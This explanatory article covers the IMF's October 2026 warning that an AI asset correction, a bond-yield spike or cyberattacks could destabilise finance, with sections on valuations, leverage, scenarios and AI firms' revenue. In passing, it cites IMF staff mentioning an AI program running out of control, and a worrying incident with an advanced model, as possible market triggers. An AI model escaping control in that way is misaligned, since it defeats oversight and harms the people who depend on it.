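# The IMF's October 2026 warning that the AI investment boom could destabilise finance

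## What did the IMF warn of in October 2026?

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) is an organisation of 191 member countries that lends to governments and promotes growth and financial stability. In October 2026, around its annual meetings in Bangkok, its staff named three near-term dangers to the world's financial system: a fall in the prices of assets tied to artificial intelligence (AI), a sharp rise in government bond yields, and cyberattacks. In the IMF's summary of the findings, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) wrote that markets had held up well because of solid growth and strong company earnings, but that all three dangers had been increasing.

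The findings come from the *Global Financial Stability Report* (GFSR), the IMF staff's twice-yearly assessment of risks to banks, funds and markets. The catalogue entry in the April edition of the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) dates the first issue to March 2002. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* covers the economy itself, including forecasts for growth and inflation. One of the GFSR's tasks is to examine the financial consequences of imbalances that the Outlook identifies, according to the launch page for the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2026* (2026).

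The three risks in the GFSR are harmful events that could happen, but IMF staff did not forecast any of them. A growth figure in the Outlook, by contrast, is what IMF economists expect to happen.

### How the warning came out

The IMF released its material in stages over ten days, starting on 6 October with the GFSR's second chapter, on hedge funds. A hedge fund is a lightly regulated investment pool for institutions and wealthy clients. It is one kind of "nonbank", a financial institution that takes no deposits, such as an insurer, pension fund or private lender. Hedge funds' assets grew from about $4 trillion in 2013 to $13 trillion in early 2026, according to the Xinhua reporter 刘 (2026), who summarised the chapter in *IMF：对冲基金快速扩张或放大市场风险*. That is still only about 5 percent of the nonbank total. The funds matter more than their share suggests because, as Peck (2026) noted in *IMF paper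 warns of hedge fund risks*, they have a powerful role in both AI stocks and the market for US government bonds, and use borrowed money in each. Hedge funds are therefore heavily involved in two of the three risks that the IMF named a week later.

On 7 October Kristalina Georgieva, the IMF's managing director, previewed the meetings in a speech in Singapore. Much of it covered energy prices and public debt, but she also discussed the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. She warned that if earnings fell short, these companies' borrowing and the large worldwide holdings of US shares "could turn a disappointment into a far-reaching shock" (quoted in Kurtenbach, *IMF chief urges countries to do more to curb debt*). She also noted that AI's benefits lag behind the heavy spending on it.

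The third chapter followed on 8 October and covered tokenization, which means recording claims on shares, bonds and other assets as digital tokens on a shared ledger. This topic is somewhat separate from the AI warning.

The IMF published the full report, *Resilience, Risk, and Transformation*, in Bangkok on the morning of 13 October. Its first chapter, "Beneath the Resilience: Rising Risks, Unresolved Vulnerabilities", describes the three risks. It was the evening of 12 October in Washington, so some American accounts give the earlier date. The new *World Economic Outlook* came out on the same day as the report.

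Two days later, the managing director published an article on AI alone, *The World Can’t Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). She argued that the boom raises demand now, through spending on data centres and hardware, and could raise supply later, by making workers and companies more productive. The later gain could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. The article also sets out a severe case, in which a fall in AI asset prices spreads through a heavily indebted group of companies that invest in and buy from one another. Because investors in many countries own AI assets, the losses would extend beyond the United States.

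### The three risks

IMF staff chose the three risks based on how likely each was to set off a shock and how severely it could affect markets. *IMF：全球金融稳定面临三大风险，主权债收益率急剧上升*, a Chinese-language article by 后 (2026) for the business news outlet Yicai, gives the fullest account of the report's reasoning. In that account, staff describe the three risks as possible short-term triggers for market turmoil and a sudden tightening of financial conditions, which would make borrowing and raising capital harder and more expensive.

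The AI risk is a "correction", a sharp fall in asset prices after a large rise. The companies at the core of the AI industry have so far been profitable, and the staff accept that this has eased the pressure on their share prices. They worry about what happens if AI investment and profits weaken or prove less lasting than investors expect. Borrowing, the concentration of money in a few companies, and circular financing (deals in which a company funds an AI firm that promises to buy the funder's products) would all deepen the fall. The staff also mention a trigger that gets less attention, court rulings on the development of AI. Georgieva adds two more, disappointing revenue at AI developers and an unsettling incident involving one of the most advanced models.

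The second risk is a disorderly jump in government bond yields. A bond's yield is the yearly return it pays at its current price, so it rises when the price falls. A bond that costs $100 and pays $4 a year has a yield of 4 percent. If its price falls to $80, a new buyer still receives $4 a year, and the yield is 5 percent (leaving aside any gain when the government repays the bond in full). Rising yields therefore mean losses for existing bondholders and make new borrowing more expensive for the government. Renewed inflation or doubts about public finances could cause such a rise. The staff saw some improvement, as trading conditions in bond markets were stable overall and hedge funds had reduced part of the positions they held with borrowed money. But a disorderly jump remained possible because governments owe a great deal and must keep replacing old bonds with new ones at current market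 yields.

The third risk is cyberattacks. Finance has become more digital and more interconnected. Vamvakidis and Wu describe how an attack on one large bank, payment system, cloud provider or software platform could spread to others and interrupt payments, trading or access to deposits. Advanced AI models help attackers, but they have also become an important tool for defence.

AI plays some part in all three risks on the IMF's list, and the risks can trigger one another, so their probabilities are not independent. Higher bond yields reduce what investors will pay today for profits expected years from now, and much of the value of AI companies depends on such profits. A serious cyberattack could damage confidence in AI as well as in banks.

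### Shocks and vulnerabilities

The report's central distinction is between a shock and the weaknesses that amplify it. The staff wrote that the three risks need not threaten financial stability by themselves, but become systemic "if they are amplified by underlying vulnerabilities", as quoted in the World Socialist Web Site's *IMF report details a financial system with rising risks and vulnerabilities* (2026). "Systemic" here means that trouble in one place stops the financial system from providing payments and credit, which harms the wider economy.

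The most important of these weaknesses is leverage, which means borrowing to hold more assets than one's own money would buy. Suppose two investors each hold $400 of AI shares. One paid the full amount with their own money. The other put in $100 and borrowed $300, so their holding is four times their own money. Prices then fall by 10 percent.

Both investors lose $40. The first now has shares worth $360, owes nothing and can wait for prices to recover. The second also has shares worth $360 but still owes $300, so only $60 of the original $100 is left, and the shares are worth six times that. If the lender allows no more than four times, an investor with no spare cash has to sell $120 of shares, a third of the holding, to repay part of the loan. Those sales push the price down further, and the next borrower has to sell too. If prices had fallen by more than 25 percent, the shares would have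 been worth less than the loan, and the lender would have borne part of the loss.

When share prices fall, investors without debts take a loss, perhaps a painful one, but indebted investors are forced to sell, which pushes prices down further. According to 刘, the main worry in the hedge fund chapter is that funds with large debts may have to sell quickly to satisfy their lenders, and if many do so together, prices drop and buyers become hard to find. The trouble can then reach the banks. *NBFIs in Focus* (2025), an introduction to hedge funds from the New York Fed, part of the US central bank, describes these funds as major trading partners of the largest banks.

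Leverage is one of several amplifiers. In the foreword to the April edition, the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* (2026) lists it with mismatches and interconnectedness, and calls the approach a "vulnerability-based framework". A liquidity mismatch arises when an institution may have to pay out at short notice but holds assets it cannot sell quickly, such as loans to private companies. Interconnectedness means that one institution's failure to pay becomes another's loss. The foreword also cautions against judging risk by recent market performance alone. On that reasoning, a calm market is weak evidence of safety, and a steep fall in AI shares would not prove the IMF right unless it also damaged lending or payments.

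Applying this framework in October, IMF staff found both strengths and weaknesses. Banks and companies had strong core balance sheets, although a stress test exposed a sizeable group of weak banks. Household debt had fallen in recent years and household wealth had risen, so a fall in share or house prices would probably cut spending without setting off a wave of defaults. But insurers and pension funds held more assets that are hard to sell, and hedge funds were crowding into the same trades with borrowed money. The World Socialist Web Site, which is hostile to the IMF, read the report as taking another financial crisis for granted, but in the sentence it quotes, a crisis depends on the vulnerabilities.

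### The economy behind the warning

Alongside these warnings, the IMF raised its forecast for world growth in 2026 to 3.1 percent, from 3.0 percent in July but still below the 3.5 percent of 2025, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). The Fund had projected the same figure a year earlier. In an address to the Bangkok meetings on 16 October, covered in Xinhua's *IMF, World Bank warn of mounting debt, divergent AI boom at Bangkok* (2026), Georgieva attributed this steadiness to "two big opposing forces": energy shortages that held growth back and AI investment that pushed it up.

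The energy shortages came from the conflict in the Middle East and the disruption of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Gulf. Xinhua's *IMF上调2026年世界经济增长预期至3.1%* (耿 and 刘, 2026) gives the IMF's estimate that the disruption could take 0.9 percentage points off world growth in 2026, before allowing for new export routes, extra production elsewhere and the release of strategic reserves. The IMF expected oil to average about $96 a barrel over the year, 41 percent more than in 2025.

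AI spending made up much of the difference, though not in the same places. Since July the IMF had raised its 2026 forecast for advanced economies by 0.4 percentage points and lowered the one for emerging and developing economies by 0.1. Only 32 countries accounted for 95 percent of world growth, down from 54 in the April count. The forecast also assumes that oil and gas shipments through Hormuz resume by March 2027 and that the boom in AI demand moderates. The correction in the GFSR would be much more abrupt than the gentle cooling the IMF already expects.

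Inflation had become a problem again. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) had already reported that the worldwide decline in inflation had stalled. By October the Fund expected prices to rise by 4.7 percent in 2026, up from 4.1 percent in 2025, before inflation eased back to 4.1 percent in 2027. Energy was the main cause, but in Singapore Georgieva also listed the AI build-out, food, tariffs, defence spending and the cost of servicing debt among the pressures on prices. The AI boom therefore supports growth but also adds to inflation, which pushes up bond yields.

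Public debt was at its highest since the Second World War, and the IMF projected that it would pass 100 percent of world output before 2030, according to AsiaOne's *IMF chief warns energy shock, growing debt and AI risks threaten global* (2026). Yields on ten-year government bonds had reached their highest since 2007 in the United States, since 2009 in Germany and since 1996 in Japan.

Financial conditions remained easy overall, even though higher bond yields meant governments were paying much more to borrow. Company earnings were strong, and Kurtenbach notes that the data centre boom had helped push share prices in many countries to record highs. Companies could still raise money fairly easily, and investors had little immediate reason to cut their borrowing.

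In past downturns, central banks could lower interest rates and governments could spend more. Vamvakidis and Wu judged that policymakers had much less room to do either after a shock, because inflation was rising again and debts were already high. The US Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan had recently raised rates, which Georgieva described as "highly appropriate".

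## Are AI share prices too high, and what could bring them down?

In October 2025, IMF staff judged, based on their models, that US shares were overpriced, though less so than in the dotcom boom, the surge in internet shares that ended in 2000. A year later, strong profits had partly eased the overvaluation, and the staff were concerned about whether those profits would last.

### How the IMF measures valuations

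The simplest measure is the price-earnings ratio, a share's price divided by the company's yearly profit per share. A share that costs $100 and earns $4 a year has a ratio of 25. IMF staff use the forward version, which is based on the profit analysts expect over the next 12 months. In the IMF's October 2025 GFSR, they found that the forward ratio of the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, was higher than it had been about 96 percent of the time since 1990.

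The staff acknowledged that the economy and the stock market have changed a great deal since 1990, so a ratio that was excessive then could be reasonable now. They therefore estimated what the ratio ought to be, using models that relate share prices to expected profit growth, the extra return investors want for holding shares, and the term premium, which is the extra yield investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. The staff varied the inputs and drew random samples from the previous five years of weekly data to produce 3,600 estimates of fair value for each date. They then averaged these, giving more weight to the models that fitted the data better.

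This put fair value at about the 81st percentile, which means US shares should have been expensive by historical standards, but less expensive than they were. The staff estimated the overvaluation at "about 10 percentage points", which is not the distance between the two percentiles. They calculate the models' error as the percentage difference between the actual ratio and fair value. If the overvaluation is measured the same way, prices would have had to fall by roughly 9 percent to reach fair value.

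Models like these can miss a bubble. If investors and analysts are too optimistic about AI, their optimism also raises the estimate of fair value. Because the samples go back only five years, a long boom gradually becomes part of the norm that the staff use to judge prices.

Concentration worried the staff more than the ratio did. Information technology companies made up 35 percent of the S&P 500's value, about the same as in the dotcom boom, but the "Magnificent 7" (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Tesla) accounted for 33 percent. To measure concentration, the staff square each company's share of the index, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. The result is the number of equally sized companies that would make an index just as concentrated. Ten companies with 10 percent each give 10. If one company has 55 percent and the other nine have 5 percent each, the result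 is about 3. By this measure, the S&P 500 was much more concentrated than in the dotcom boom. Its concentration had also risen far more over the previous decade than that of comparable indices in Europe, Japan and China.

Seven companies made up a third of the index, so a 40 percent fall in their shares would take about 13 percent off the index even if every other share price held steady. US households had about 30 percent of their assets in shares, much of it in funds that track such indices. Many people who bought an index fund to spread their risk therefore depended heavily on a few technology companies.

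### From October 2025 to October 2026

The IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report, October 2025* (2025) became known for the word "complacent". IMF staff concluded that investors were paying too little attention to what could go wrong. Share prices had fallen sharply in April 2025, when the United States announced new tariffs, but had since recovered faster than profit forecasts. Market volatility had also dropped, although measures of economic uncertainty remained high.

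The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (January 2026) attributes wider swings in share prices in November 2025 to doubts about future returns in AI. IMF staff noted that investors increasingly wanted to see AI revenue that could justify "lofty valuations". Even so, the shares of the largest technology companies had pulled further ahead of the rest of the market.

The accounts of the October 2026 GFSR describe valuations in words and give no new percentiles to compare with the 96th and the 81st. 国际金融报, a Chinese financial newspaper, lists excessive valuations of AI assets among the report's prominent risks, while 后 stresses the relief that profits had brought. The two accounts are compatible, because a share's price can rise while falling relative to expected profit. Suppose a share goes from $100 to $120 while its expected yearly profit goes from $4 to $6. Its price-earnings ratio has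 fallen from 25 to 20. Whether the share has really become cheaper depends on whether the company earns the $6, and on its profits in later years.

| | October 2025 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price-earnings ratio | 96th percentile since 1990 | Below dotcom levels |
| Fair value in the staff's models | 81st percentile | No figure in these accounts |
| Concentration | Seven companies make up 33 percent of the S&P 500 | Still a factor that would deepen a fall |
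| Main concern | Complacent investors, stretched prices | Profits and investment that may not last |

### Why small changes in expectations move prices so much

A share is worth what its owner will receive from it in the future. Money that arrives later is worth less today, because the owner could have invested it elsewhere in the meantime. If payouts grow at the same rate forever, the value of all of them together comes to a short formula:

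price = payout / (required return − growth)

The payout is next year's payment to the shareholder. The required return is the yearly return investors insist on, roughly the yield on safe government bonds plus extra for risk. If the payout is 1, the required return is 8 percent and the payout grows 5 percent a year, the first payment is worth 1/1.08 today, or about 0.93. Each later payment is worth 1.05/1.08, or about 97 percent, of the one before it. The endless series of payments adds up to 1/(0.08 − 0.05), or 33.3.

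Small changes in either rate have a large effect:

| Required return | Growth | Price | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 5% | 33.3 | |
| 8% | 4% | 25 | −25% |
| 9% | 5% | 25 | −25% |
| 9% | 4% | 20 | −40% |

Next year's payout is the same in all of these cases. The price falls by up to 40 percent only because investors change their minds about growth, the return they need, or both. In the first case, about three quarters of the share's value comes from payments more than ten years away, so little in today's accounts could prove an optimist or a pessimist right.

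Expensive shares are also the most sensitive to changes in expected growth. If growth were 2 percent instead of 5, the share in the example would be worth 16.7, and a one-point fall in growth would lower its price by 14 percent instead of 25. This is one reason an AI company's share price can fall sharply after news that barely moves a food producer's.

The formula has serious limits. It works only when the required return is higher than growth, and no company can outgrow the whole economy forever. Many technology companies pay out little and reinvest most of their profits, so the "payout" is partly hypothetical. The required return and growth also tend to move together. When growth disappoints across the economy, interest rates often fall, which limits the fall in share prices.

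The example's most important limitation is that it assumes growth stays lower forever. If growth drops to 4 percent for only five years and then returns to 5, the price falls by about 4 percent rather than 25. A poor year or two for AI companies should therefore do limited damage by itself. Prices would fall a lot only if investors decided they had been wrong about the long run, or demanded a higher return for a long time.

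### How far the dotcom comparison holds

The IMF's October 2025 *World Economic Outlook* said an AI bust "could rival the dot-com crash of 2000–01 in severity" because a few technology companies dominate share indices and lightly regulated private lenders help fund the industry.

Jason Wu, who co-wrote the IMF's October 2026 summary, gave a more reassuring view in an interview with Yicai on 23 October. Wu said the biggest difference from the dotcom boom is that many companies now make considerable profits, whereas hardly any made real profits then. Price-earnings ratios are also lower than they were then.

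The contrast is a little too strong, because Microsoft, Intel and Cisco, which made much of the internet's equipment and software, were all highly profitable in 2000 and their shares still each lost more than half their value. Profits kept the companies in business but did not protect investors who had paid too much for the shares. Wu's point about lower ratios is therefore more important, and it fits the October 2025 estimates, in which overvaluation was well below its dotcom peak.

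But the ratio is reassuring only if the profits in it are sound, and Wu's own description of the industry gives some reason for doubt. The makers of chips and other hardware earn a great deal, but the frontier labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, spend much more cash than they bring in. The hyperscalers are investing heavily in the hope that AI will raise their revenue from advertising and other businesses, and Wu is unsure whether such gains will last.

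These groups are one another's customers. Much of a chipmaker's profit comes from hyperscalers and labs, so it depends on their willingness to keep spending. The chipmaker records the whole sale as revenue at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. The industry's combined profits therefore look better during a building boom than they will when building slows, even if nobody has done anything improper.

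If the spending stopped, chipmakers' profits would fall, and investors would probably also pay less for each dollar of profit. A 20 percent fall in profits together with a drop in the ratio from 25 to 20 lowers the share price by 36 percent. A buyer who took comfort from the ratio of 25 would have been looking at profits that were about to shrink. (Whether AI's customers are getting enough from it to keep the spending going is the subject of the next section.)

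In two other respects, the present boom looks more dangerous than the one in 2000, because share indices are more concentrated by the IMF's measure and physical investment is larger. The economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that US spending on data centres and related infrastructure will exceed $10 trillion over the seven years to 2032, according to 凤凰网's *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on reporting by the *Wall Street Journal*. That is about 3.6 percent of US output a year, a larger share than the country spent building its railways, its electricity grid or the internet. Today's shares may therefore have less far to fall than internet shares did, but a halt in investment would hurt the economy more.

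Wu's comparison is good evidence against a repeat of the most extreme prices of 2000, but much weaker evidence against a large fall, because the profits that make today's prices look reasonable could decline.

### What could set off a fall

The first trigger on the IMF's list is weaker or less durable AI investment and profits. How long they last matters as much as how large they are. In the example above, a company could meet every expectation for ten years and still be worth far less today if investors lost confidence in its profits in the decades after that.

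In the January *Update*, IMF staff described what would happen if AI raised productivity less than people hoped. Technology companies would cut investment, and companies in other industries would spend less on adopting AI. Unneeded equipment would quickly become obsolete. Share prices would fall for longer, and households that felt poorer would buy less.

AI companies could also disappoint their shareholders even if the technology succeeds. The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* noted that stronger competition could reduce AI companies' markups, the gap between a product's price and the cost of providing it, "even if productivity gains are realized". If several companies offer models of similar quality, they may have to pass most of the gains on to customers through lower prices. The economy would benefit, but AI companies would earn less than is needed to justify their share prices.

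AI's success could also hurt share prices by raising interest rates. 凤凰网 describes a scenario in the October 2026 Outlook in which AI delivers what its makers promise, but chipmakers and other suppliers cannot keep up with demand. Inflation and interest rates rise, and growth slows for a while before the productivity gains arrive. In the formula, the required return rises before growth does. Government bond yields had already been rising in 2026, for reasons that go well beyond AI. According to Yicai, a single report on US inflation caused heavy falls in American and Asian shares in the week before Wu's interview.

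Court rulings could also bring share prices down, because a single judgment can change the rules for a whole industry in a day. One account of the October GFSR mentions judgments on AI development without naming particular cases. A ruling that developers must pay for the copyrighted works in their training data, for example, would raise costs for many AI companies at once. A ruling that they are liable for harm done by their models would also raise costs, and would make future profits harder to predict.

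Politics can also bring share prices down. In early November, the Thai news article *IMF เตือนหุ้น AI ร่วงหนัก* (posttoday, 2026) linked a worldwide sell-off in technology shares to Democratic election victories in the United States, which had raised fears of new controls on AI and data centres. IMF staff also mention an AI program running out of control, which could damage confidence in AI companies long before it affected their profits.

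Some of these triggers would affect only a few companies, and none is certain to occur. Georgieva thinks some turbulence is unavoidable even if AI's benefits arrive, because people tend to overestimate what a new technology will do in the short run and underestimate what it will do later. In November she called enthusiasm for AI "way too high", according to EconoTimes' *IMF Chief Sees More AI Market Correction as Debt Risks Rise* (2026). She saw no major correction then but expected "perhaps a little bit more".

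### What a correction would cost the world economy

IMF economists have made several estimates of the cost, none of them a prediction, by adding a hypothetical shock to a model of the world economy and comparing the result with their main forecast.

| Scenario | Assumed fall in share prices | Effect on the world economy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 Outlook, used again in January 2026 | "Modest" in the United States, no figure given | Growth 0.4 percent lower in 2026 |
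| April 2026 Outlook | 20 percent in the United States, 15 percent elsewhere | Output 1.2 percent lower in 2026 |
| October 2026 Outlook, as reported by 凤凰网 | A plunge, no figure given | Growth up to 1.3 percentage points lower in 2028 |

The estimated loss of 0.4 percent reflects more than a fall in AI shares. In the October 2025 scenario, that fall was part of a general tightening of financial conditions, in which companies everywhere also paid more to borrow. The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech Driven Boom* (2026), a blog post from January, adds that the loss would be larger if technology investment dropped more sharply or share prices fell further. It puts the possible gain from AI in 2026 at 0.3 percent of world activity, similar in size to the 0.4 percent loss.

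The April scenario is the most informative because IMF staff published its assumptions and how much each part contributes to the total effect. It begins when investors and companies lower their expectations of AI. Total US investment falls 3 percent below the forecast in 2026, undoing the recent surge in technology spending. That fall in investment reduces world output by only 0.2 to 0.3 percent. The United States imports much of its AI equipment, which limits the direct damage to its economy and shifts part of the loss to the Asian countries that make the equipment.

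Share prices then drop by 20 percent in the United States, about half as much as after the dotcom boom. Households spend less because they are less wealthy, and companies invest less because raising money costs more. The extra interest companies pay for risk rises by 0.75 percentage points in the United States and by 0.5 to 1 point elsewhere. These effects take a further 0.6 to 0.7 percent off world output, more than twice the loss from the fall in AI investment itself.

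The last part is a rise in the term premium on government bonds, which lowers output by another 0.3 percent. Investors also want fewer American assets, and the dollar loses 6 percent of its value. This helps US exporters and hurts their competitors, and the effects roughly cancel out worldwide. In total, output in 2026 is 1.5 percent lower in the United States, 1 percent lower in the euro area and 0.3 percent lower in China.

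A loss of 1.2 percent is equal to almost two fifths of the growth the IMF expected for the whole of 2026, which would mean a bad year but not a collapse. But staff did not include the failure of a bank or an investment fund among the shocks they modelled, so the estimate leaves out the kind of financial crisis that the GFSR is mainly about. In the scenario, central banks also respond to the downturn by keeping interest rates lower than in the main forecast, which would be harder at a time of rising rates.

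The October figure of up to 1.3 points comes from the most pessimistic of three scenarios. In that scenario, AI falls short of expectations or AI companies earn much less than investors hoped, US investment declines, Asian exports suffer and the dollar weakens. posttoday reports that world output would be 1.1 percent below expectations in 2028. The first figure refers to growth in a single year and the second to the level of output, so they are not interchangeable.

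The economists assumed different shocks in different years, and in April they chose a much harsher one, so the rise from 0.4 to 1.2 to 1.3 is not evidence that the danger tripled within a year. According to 凤凰网, the IMF did not say which of its three October scenarios was most likely.

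## Is AI earning enough to justify the spending?

AI is not yet earning enough to justify the spending. AI companies' revenue is rising very fast, but it is small compared with what they have promised to spend, and economists see only faint signs that AI has made the wider economy more productive. The spending will pay off only if both revenue and productivity improve a great deal.

IANS's *IMF warns AI boom could spark market turmoil* (2026), a news agency's account of Georgieva's article, reports that markets could become unstable if investment, corporate borrowing and expected profits run ahead of actual gains in productivity (output per hour of work). Investor Daily's *IMF flags tech boom, repricing threats rising* reports that the IMF already thought in October 2025 that weak productivity gains from AI could make technology share prices fall abruptly.

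People arguing about whether AI is paying off often mix up investment in data centres, AI companies' revenue and their customers' productivity, though good news about one is weak evidence about the others. Building data centres creates demand for builders and chipmakers, even if the buildings later stand empty. AI companies earn revenue when customers pay for their models. Those customers become more productive only if AI helps them produce more or better work per hour.

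### Why the benefits come later

Georgieva expects the benefits of AI to lag behind the spending. According to IANS, she argues that this is because businesses have to redesign their products, processes and working methods, not just add AI to what they already do.

Electricity is the classic example of a technology whose benefits came late. Factories once ran on a large central engine that drove every machine through belts. Rinehart (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that electric power made a different kind of factory possible, but only for manufacturers willing to redesign their plants. The big change came after 1914–17, more than thirty years after the first public power stations opened.

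While companies retrain staff and reorganise to use AI, they spend hours on work that official statistics mostly do not count as output. Measured productivity therefore stays flat or dips at first, then rises once the new methods work. Economists call this pattern a productivity J-curve. The New York Fed (2026) illustrated it in May using earlier work by Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson.

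International Business Times' *AI Boom Meets War And Rising Debt* (2026) reports that Georgieva hopes AI will add half a percentage point a year to world growth, raising it from around 3 percent to 3.5 percent, but only if countries adopt AI successfully. After ten years, the world economy would be about 5 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. After one year, it would be half a percent larger, a difference that is easy to miss among ordinary forecasting errors.

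Georgieva also expects AI investment to exceed what the world spent on railways, the electricity grid and the internet. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) bases the $10 trillion estimate for the United States on 183 gigawatts of data centre capacity due for completion by 2032, at about $41 billion a gigawatt, plus early spending on later projects.

The comparison with railways is weak because track and tunnels last for decades, while roughly two thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, which ages quickly. If the equipment lasts five years and the buildings and power supply last twenty, each gigawatt loses about $6 billion of its value a year, and 183 gigawatts lose about $1.1 trillion. Owners would have to earn that amount, a little over 3 percent of current US output, on top of the cost of electricity and staff before making any profit. If the equipment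 lasted eight years, the annual loss would drop to about $750 billion.

Customers outside the United States would pay part of this, and some of the return would come from better advertising and other existing businesses rather than from AI sales. Even so, investors in AI have less time to see a return than investors in electricity had, because they would have to replace the chips two or three times if they waited fifteen years for factories to reorganise.

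### What the building work adds to the economy

The United States spends about $840 billion a year, or 2.5 percent of its output, on data centres and the equipment inside them. AI has added far less than that to the economy, according to *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* (Furman, 2026).

Furman, an economist and former chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to compare the economy during the boom with a simulated one without it. Some spending on computers would have happened anyway, so he counted only the amount above the 2015–2022 trend. That amount reached 1.3 percent of GDP (the value of everything a country produces) by the third quarter of 2026.

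He assumed that 75 percent of the spending went on imports. Imported chips and servers add to another country's GDP, so about 1 of the 1.3 percentage points does not count towards US GDP. That leaves US GDP about 0.3 percent higher than it would have been without the boom. This is the total effect since the boom began in mid-2024, not an annual one.

Rising share prices have supported US demand about as much as the building work has. When Furman added them to the simulation, GDP was 0.6 percent higher and unemployment about 0.3 percentage points lower. About half of AI's support for demand therefore depends on share prices staying high.

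The boom has also put pressure on other borrowers. The US economy was already close to full employment, with inflation above the Federal Reserve's target, so extra demand tends to push up interest rates. Private investment outside computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8 percent of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1 percent. Spending on factory construction fell by 22 percent in a year, after adjusting for costs. AI need not be the main cause of those declines, but spending on data centres can displace other investment rather than add to it.

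In the Federal Reserve's model, an end to the boom has roughly the opposite effect, but faster. If the building stopped and the gains in AI shares disappeared, US growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, well short of a recession. Furman does not treat this estimate as final because it comes from a single model. The IMF's April scenario, with US output 1.5 percent lower, is harsher partly because it adds a rise in borrowing costs and a fall in share prices around the world.

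The small US figure is compatible with the IMF's view that AI has held up the world economy, because equipment that America imports counts as output in the country that makes it. Georgieva said in Bangkok that many of the gains go to Asian economies that supply the hardware (Shalal and Wee, 2026, *AI investment keeps global growth around 3%, with major Asia benefits*).

None of this is evidence that AI is useful. Furman left productivity gains out of the simulation, and building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not it later has customers.

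### What AI companies earn

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives the clearest view of an AI company's finances because it had to publish them before selling shares to the public. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, about twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to Fortune's article on its 2 November filing, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

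The company made an operating loss of $567 million, or about 3 cents for each dollar of revenue, after an operating profit the quarter before. It mainly blamed expensive short-term contracts for computing power. A company that rents capacity at high prices is probably short of computers, so the operating loss is not a sign of weak demand. The much larger net loss of $23.3 billion was mostly an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are debt that can turn into shares.

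The more worrying number in the filing is about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. At last quarter's pace, revenue would be $68 billion a year, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue.

Revenue takes much less time to add up to $895 billion if it grows, as the table shows. The table starts from revenue of $17 billion a quarter and adds all later revenue until it reaches that total.

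| If revenue grows by | Time to reach $895 billion | Yearly revenue by then |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 years | $68 billion |
| 20% a year | 6.6 years | $230 billion |
| 50% a year | 4.5 years | $410 billion |
| 100% a year | 3.2 years | $640 billion |
| 47% a quarter | 1.9 years | $1.2 trillion |

The last row uses Anthropic's actual growth between the second and third quarters. No company could sustain that rate for long, and growth had already slowed from about 144 percent the quarter before. Those percentages imply that Anthropic added nearly $7 billion of quarterly revenue in the second quarter and about $5.4 billion in the third, so growth also slowed in dollars. If it kept adding $5.4 billion every quarter, total revenue would reach $895 billion in a little under four years.

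The sum gives a sense of scale but cannot show whether Anthropic will be able to pay. Revenue also has to cover salaries and other costs, and the commitments fall due over several years. The commitments also buy computing power that Anthropic cannot grow without. The danger is that a company cannot easily cancel a commitment, while its customers can stop paying whenever they find something cheaper or better.

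A year earlier, OpenAI's commitments were even larger relative to its revenue. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company expected to end the year with annualised revenue of more than $20 billion, against commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Those commitments equalled about 70 years of revenue at that rate. Both numbers will have changed since. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* puts weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, up from just over 800 million a year before. But most people who use a chatbot do not pay for it, and in December Fortune carried reports that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating.

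*What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, by Wachter and Wachter, tries to infer from the spending itself how much AI would have to improve to justify it. The five largest US technology companies invested $380 billion in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice as much in 2026. Wachter and Wachter argue that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. In their model, where productivity occasionally leaps, investing this much makes sense only if a leap would raise productivity in the AI sector to about 2.7 times its earlier level.

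This is an estimate of what investors must believe if they are acting sensibly, and they can be wrong. In one version of the model, the leap has a 50 percent chance of happening in each of two years. If the two chances are independent, there is a one in four chance that it happens in neither year, and the companies will have built the data centres anyway.

### What AI's users produce

AI should show its value first in software, because programmers adopted it early and their work leaves detailed records. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026).

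A gap like this is what one would expect if AI speeds up one stage of a job and leaves the others alone. Suppose a release takes 100 hours of work, of which 36 go on writing code and the rest on planning, reviewing and testing. An increase of 180 percent means programmers write code 2.8 times as fast, so those 36 hours become about 13. The release now takes 77 hours, and the same team can produce 30 percent more of them. (The split of hours is invented to show how the numbers can fit together.)

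Thirty percent more releases would still be a very large gain for any industry. But the flat downloads suggest that some of the extra software was worth little to anyone. Downloads are an imperfect measure, though, because companies also write a lot of software for their own use.

The effect is much smaller across the whole economy. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the evidence up to about June for the Federal Reserve, found that AI had so far had only a small effect on total US productivity. Adoption was growing rapidly, but most companies used AI lightly or not at all. US productivity growth had picked up in recent years, but for reasons that mostly predated generative AI.

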